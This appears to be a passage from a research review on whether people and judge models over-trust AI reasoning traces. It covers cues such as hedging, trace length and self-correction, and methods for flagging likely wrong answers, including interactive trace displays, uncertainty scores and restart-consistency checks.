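Readers are right to treat stated doubt as a warning, since Sadi and colleagues found hedges in 24.7% of wrong factual answers and 11.1% of right ones. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, people accepted 84% of hedged answers and 91% of the rest. At those rates, readers would accept 89.3% of the wrong answers and 90.2% of the right ones, compared with 91% of both if they ignored the hedges.

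Taking the hedges into account would lead people to reject fewer than two more of every 100 wrong answers. This calculation is rough, because it combines two studies with different questions and wording, but it shows how a cue can move readers in the right direction and still prevent few errors.

### Doubt inside the trace

Words such as "wait" in the middle of a long trace are harder to interpret than a closing sentence about certainty, and there is little evidence on how people read them. In *ReTrace* (2025), a study of interactive diagrams of reasoning traces, some participants reported more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitation. Most of the others reported more trust, which they linked to understanding the reasoning better.

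The questions in that study were easy, and people who read the raw trace got 17 of 18 right, so doubt had almost no room to improve their judgement. The comments also came from people using different displays, so some of their confidence may have come from a clear diagram rather than from the hesitation.

Participants in the experiment by Sun and colleagues made similar comments. Several valued reasoning in which the model stated how certain it was. Some also liked visible self-correction and saw it as a reason for trust, and one said the most helpful feature was when the AI "corrects itself and corrects its answer".

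This is not necessarily a mistake, since a real correction makes the answer more reliable. In the trace counts on visual puzzles, Wang separated phrases that mark a correction, such as "scratch that", from general markers such as "wait" and "hmm". Readers would need to make a similar distinction and also judge whether the correction was right.

People surveyed by Bhambri and colleagues found summaries much easier to follow than the traces. If people trust reasoning more when it is easier to follow, a summary could earn more trust than the trace it came from. This is a conjecture, because the participants rated the clarity of the reasoning, not their trust in it.

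### Comparing readers' reactions with the evidence

The table sets readers' reactions to each cue beside the cue's relation to wrong answers.

| Cue | Relation to wrong answers | Effect on readers | Do the two match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any visible reasoning | None in products that show it with every answer | More agreement with the model | No, when the model knows less than the reader |
| Longer reasoning | More common with wrong answers, especially in mathematics | No difference between one and three condensed paragraphs | Not tested with full traces |
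| Longer wait | Weak and indirect | Higher ratings for thoughtfulness in the laboratory, no detectable gain in votes | No, if people take the wait as care |
| Hesitation within a trace | More common with wrong answers, but largely because their traces are longer | More doubt for some readers, more trust for others | Unclear |
| Stated doubt or certainty | Doubt is more common with wrong answers, but most wrong answers have none | Doubt lowers acceptance and certainty raises it | Yes, but the benefit is small |
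| A flaw in a step | Strong | Lower trust if the reader notices it | Yes, for flaws that readers notice |

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues is an important exception to the first row. People who saw R1's raw traces accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Those traces contained real working, while participants in the hiring experiment read text that a prompt had shaped to support the recommendation. This might explain the different results, but so might the task or the small size of the exam experiment.

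The largest gap in the evidence is about long traces. To test whether people trust longer traces more when they should trust them less, researchers would need to show participants full traces of different lengths from one model at one effort setting. They would also need right and wrong answers at each length, to measure how often people accept each kind.

The long and short traces should also come from repeated attempts at the same problem, like those Yi and colleagues compared. Otherwise people might reject an answer because the question looks hard rather than because the trace is long.

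So far, the evidence that users mistake a long trace for careful work is indirect. People rated responses as more thoughtful after an artificial delay, and visitors to compar:IA favoured longer answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's estimate implies that an answer twice as long as its rival won about 10 percentage points more often. But that result is about the length of answers, not traces, and some of the longer answers may have been better.

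## How could reasoning be shown so that it warns people?

Researchers have made reasoning easier to follow by rearranging it, but their experiments did not measure whether people then catch more wrong answers. Other researchers have used programs to estimate from a trace how likely its answer is to be wrong. These estimates separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but they require access to the model that chat users lack. It is also unclear how much they improve on predictions based only on the trace's length.

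### Rearranging the trace

The *ReTrace* system turns a raw trace into an interactive diagram. A program splits the trace at line breaks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro groups the pieces into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, rechecking it and stating the answer. Gemini also summarises each phase. One display shows the phases as four blocks of equal size. The other shows them on a timeline, with each phase sized in proportion to its number of steps. In both, readers can click through the summaries to the original text.

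Eighteen participants each reviewed three traces from DeepSeek's R1, one as raw text and one in each of the two displays. They described the model's strategy better with either display (a median score of 1.5 out of 2) than with the raw text (1 out of 2). They found the blocks less demanding than the raw text (a median workload of 12.5 out of 100, compared with 20.5) but did not finish significantly faster.

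The displays showed some of the information that participants had to work out from the raw text, including the share of a trace the model had spent rechecking. When participants estimated that share, their median error was 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and 0.3 with the displays.

The questions were too easy to test whether the displays help people catch errors. Showing what share of a trace's steps are rechecking could also mislead readers. One question asked how many years separated two events in a passage, and 88% of the steps in R1's trace were rechecking. A reader who took this as a sign of doubt would be suspicious of the answer, even though the question needed only a simple subtraction.

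*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that lets people change a model's reasoning as well as read it. Hippo uses GPT-4o to arrange R1's trace as a tree of topics. Users can add, edit or delete parts of the tree, and the model then writes its answer from the edited version. Hippo also pauses where the reasoning depends on something only the user knows. If the trace for a question about holidays contains "Wait, what is the user's budget?", the user can supply the budget before the model continues.

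These pauses might prevent wrong answers to questions that lack a key detail. Sadi and colleagues found that models rarely stated their assumptions when answering such questions.

Sixteen people used both Hippo and an editable plain-text version to think through moral dilemmas, such as whether to intervene in the finances of parents with failing memories. On a seven-point scale, they rated their awareness of the model's assumptions at 6.25 with Hippo and 4.69 with the plain text, and their confidence in their own decision at 6.06 with Hippo and 5.06 with the plain text.

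Hippo did not clearly change how cautiously participants read the final response. Seven were more cautious with it, seven were less cautious and two were the same. Pang and colleagues write that Hippo helped users identify and interrupt "erroneous generations", but the dilemmas had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure how many errors people caught. One participant also thought less of the model because it paused to ask so often.

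A clearer layout does not necessarily help people notice errors. When Lim and colleagues compared six formats for short pieces of reasoning, students flagged nearly all the faulty pieces in every format.

### Warnings computed from the trace

A program could calculate a score and flag doubtful answers, so that users wouldn't have to interpret the trace themselves. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* by measuring the model's uncertainty at every token.

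One of their measures is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Another is entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible tokens, which also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. When the chosen token has a probability of 0.9, p(1 − p) is 0.09, but the entropy is 0.33 if one alternative has all the remaining probability and 0.79 if a hundred share it equally. A third measure estimates how much the probability would vary if the model's parameters were slightly different.

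Grünefeld and colleagues calculated each measure for both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which gave six curves per trace. They described each curve by its average near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They then trained a simple classifier on answers already marked right or wrong. Uncertainty tended to fall more steeply and less evenly in traces that led to right answers.

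On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the first 300 tokens of a trace gave an AUROC of up to 0.801, nearly as high as the best result for full traces. A product could therefore warn the user or restart the model before the model finishes.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured uncertainty about the answer rather than about the next token. After each step of reasoning, Zhao had the model complete the problem five times and calculated the entropy of the five answers. The entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.67 if they split three to two and 1.61 if they all differ.

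In a pilot with 300 GSM8K problems and a 7-billion-parameter model, 68.8% of answers were right when entropy never rose from one step to the next, compared with 46.8% when it rose at least once. The total fall in entropy did not predict whether the answer was right. Zhao suggests this is because a model can settle quickly on a wrong answer.

Another method is to restart the model partway through its reasoning. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each trace after three-quarters of its tokens and had the model write the rest again. On the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b reached the same answer again in 95.5% of cases when its original answer was right and 61.7% when it was wrong. On a set of olympiad-level science questions, the rates were 66.0% and 22.3%. The comparisons were made within each problem, so differences in difficulty do not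 explain the gap.

| Method | How well it separates right and wrong answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty at each token | AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 on grade-school mathematics and 0.52 to 0.80 on logic problems | Token probabilities, the model's parameters for one measure, and answers already marked right or wrong |
| Entropy of answers after each step | 68.8% right if entropy never rises, 46.8% if it does (pilot) | The text of each step and a way to make the model answer from there |
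| Restarting partway through | AUROC of 0.54 to 0.80 among attempts at the same problem | The raw trace and a way to make the model continue from the cut |

These signals would miss many errors and flag many right answers. In Zhao's pilot, flagging every answer whose entropy rose would have caught 42 of the 111 wrong answers, but also flagged 37 of the 189 right ones. On MATH-500, a harder set, the same rule would have caught about 84% of the wrong answers but also flagged more than half of the right ones.

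Restarting has a similar weakness. If gpt-oss-120b's AIME rates applied to a model that is right 80% of the time, about two-thirds of the answers that changed after a restart would be wrong. But about six in ten of the wrong answers would not change.

It is also unclear how much better these methods are than using the length of the trace. Zhao found that, across all cut-offs, ranking answers from the shortest trace to the longest worked about as well as ranking them by the entropy rule. When each method kept 74% of the answers, 68.8% of those kept by the entropy rule were right, compared with 65.6% of those kept by length. Iwase and colleagues compared restarting with five other signals, but not with length. Grünefeld and colleagues used one trace per problem, so their results partly reflect how hard each problem was.

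Zhao's results are also unstable. The model got 63% of the pilot problems right but about 90% in a later run on the full GSM8K test set, which included the pilot problems. The two runs probably differed in more than size. In the later run, answers were still right more often when entropy never rose (93.2%) than when it did (81.7%).

Outside developers can use these methods on open models, but not on models whose companies withhold the raw trace. The companies could run the calculations themselves and show users a simple flag. But the three studies measured only cue validity, so they can't show whether people would check the flagged answers or trust the rest too much.

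### Another model as the reader

A second model could read the entire trace and tell the user whether to trust the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested how well models do this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They gave each judge model a question and an answer, with or without the trace, and told it to reply "certain" only if it was sure the answer was correct.

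The table shows results for 500 short factual questions. Its figures are calculated from the published rates, counting "certain" as accepting the answer. Each cell gives the result without the trace, then with it.

| Judge | Model that wrote the answer and trace | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Sensitivity (d-prime) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% | 2.5 → 0.7 |
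| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% | 2.6 → 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.9 → 1.6 |

Reading DeepSeek-V3.1's traces made both judges far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted almost every answer, and its accuracy as a judge fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when its answer is wrong.

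Tu and colleagues also report that strong judges sometimes made good use of the traces from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Claude's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But Qwen3-8B got only 23.2% of these questions right, so a judge could score better just by rejecting more answers. Claude rejected many more answers, both right and wrong, and its sensitivity fell slightly.

The opposite happened on GSM8K, where GPT-4o's share of correct verdicts rose from 66.4% to 95.0% when it read the traces. But 95.6% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were right, so accepting every answer would have done as well.

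Judges also responded to features of the text unrelated to the answer. Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences to Qwen3-8B's traces, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original traces, 18.4% when the sentences came at the beginning, and 39.2% when they came at the end.

A judge that worked through the question before giving its verdict might do better. Tu and colleagues did not allow this, to limit computation, and their judges are older than the current leading models. Still, GPT-4o was much better at flagging wrong answers when it saw DeepSeek-V3.1's answers without the reasoning, rejecting 83% of the wrong ones and 6% of the right ones. On questions like these, users who want a second opinion may be better off giving another model only the answer.

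### What a summary does to length and doubt

A summary hides how long the trace is. A chat product could show the number of reasoning tokens beside the summary, but the number alone would mean little, because a normal length for one subject may be long for another. The provider could compare the trace's length with that of the model's other traces on similar questions at the same effort setting, and tell the user when it is unusually long.

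A summary may also drop words of doubt, but a larger risk is that the summarising model adds words of confidence. *ReTrace* gives an example in which R1 works out how much more money a girl needs for a wallet. Near the end of the trace, R1 wrote "I think $5 is correct." Gemini's summary describes this as "confidently stating" the answer. R1 had also repeated the same short sum several times and tried it once as an equation. Gemini summarised this as having "rigorously verified" the result.

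The $5 answer was right, so this summary would not have harmed the reader. The same wording could make a wrong answer more persuasive, since Sun and colleagues found that people accept more answers when the reasoning ends with a sentence expressing certainty. One example can't show how often summaries make a model sound more certain than it did in the trace. A company could measure this by comparing its summaries with the traces, since it has both.

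The raw text beneath each summary in *ReTrace* lets readers find such a change, but only if they open it. A summary could also quote the model's statement of doubt, which would add only a few words.

### Changing what people see before they decide

Another option is to make people think before they read the model's reasoning. Pang and colleagues draw on research into cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people at the moment of decision so that they think analytically instead of relying on a quick impression. They cite a 2021 study in which Buçinca and colleagues concluded that these interruptions can reduce overreliance on AI.

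Deciding first does not remove the influence of visible reasoning. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, participants decided first in every round, but seeing reasoning still made them agree more often with a model that lacked a key fact.

Working out an answer before seeing the model's is most useful when the user can solve the problem. People who can't have nothing reliable to compare with the model's answer, so making them commit to a guess would take time and might not help.

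Showing arguments for and against an answer could help these users, although the drop in accepted wrong answers in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues could have been due to chance. This display has a practical advantage over the computed warnings, because the model that wrote the arguments needed only the question and the answer. A developer could add it to a product whose provider hides the reasoning, but it would require one more request to a model and give the user more text to read.

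### What people do without prompting

Most of these proposals depend on people reading the reasoning or acting on a warning. All 16 people in the Hippo study used chatbots at least weekly, but nine said they rarely reviewed a model's reasoning, two said they never did, and only one said they always did.

Real conversations show how often people question an answer in the chat itself. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The data came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations with several chatbots, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent.

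A language model sorted the replies into three groups. Users were checking if they asked for a source or confirmation, challenging if they disputed the answer or offered a correction, and accepting if they carried on without doing either. Biswas and Lin left out replies that did not engage with a checkable claim. In the remaining 368,644 pairs, users checked or challenged 28.7% of answers.

This figure may overstate or understate how often people verify answers. It leaves out people who looked up the answer elsewhere, and it includes people who only asked the same chatbot whether it was sure. It also excludes answers that received no reply. Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were correct, so their data can't show whether people questioned the incorrect ones.

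Expressions of uncertainty in the answer made little difference. When the answer contained them, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. For example, if users normally check 10 answers for every 100 they accept, they would check 11 when the answer expresses uncertainty. Both ratios were nearly a quarter higher when the chatbot suggested verifying the answer. The suggestion may not be the cause, because chatbots may suggest checking on the kinds of question where people would doubt the answer anyway.

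The results for visible reasoning are harder to interpret. Biswas and Lin report that reasoning text was associated more with challenging than with checking in ShareChat, while the opposite was true in WildChat. Neither comparison shows whether people who could see the reasoning questioned answers more often than people who could not. The records also don't show whether users read the reasoning.

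Answers often gave users little help in checking them. About 32% appeared to cite research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The program that detected these appeals to authority was right in about two-thirds of the cases the researchers checked, so the true share of such answers may be closer to 21%.

Questioning was also concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people began by asking for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they began with a writing task (5.2%). A display that relies on users to look for problems would therefore be most useful in conversations where they already question the model.
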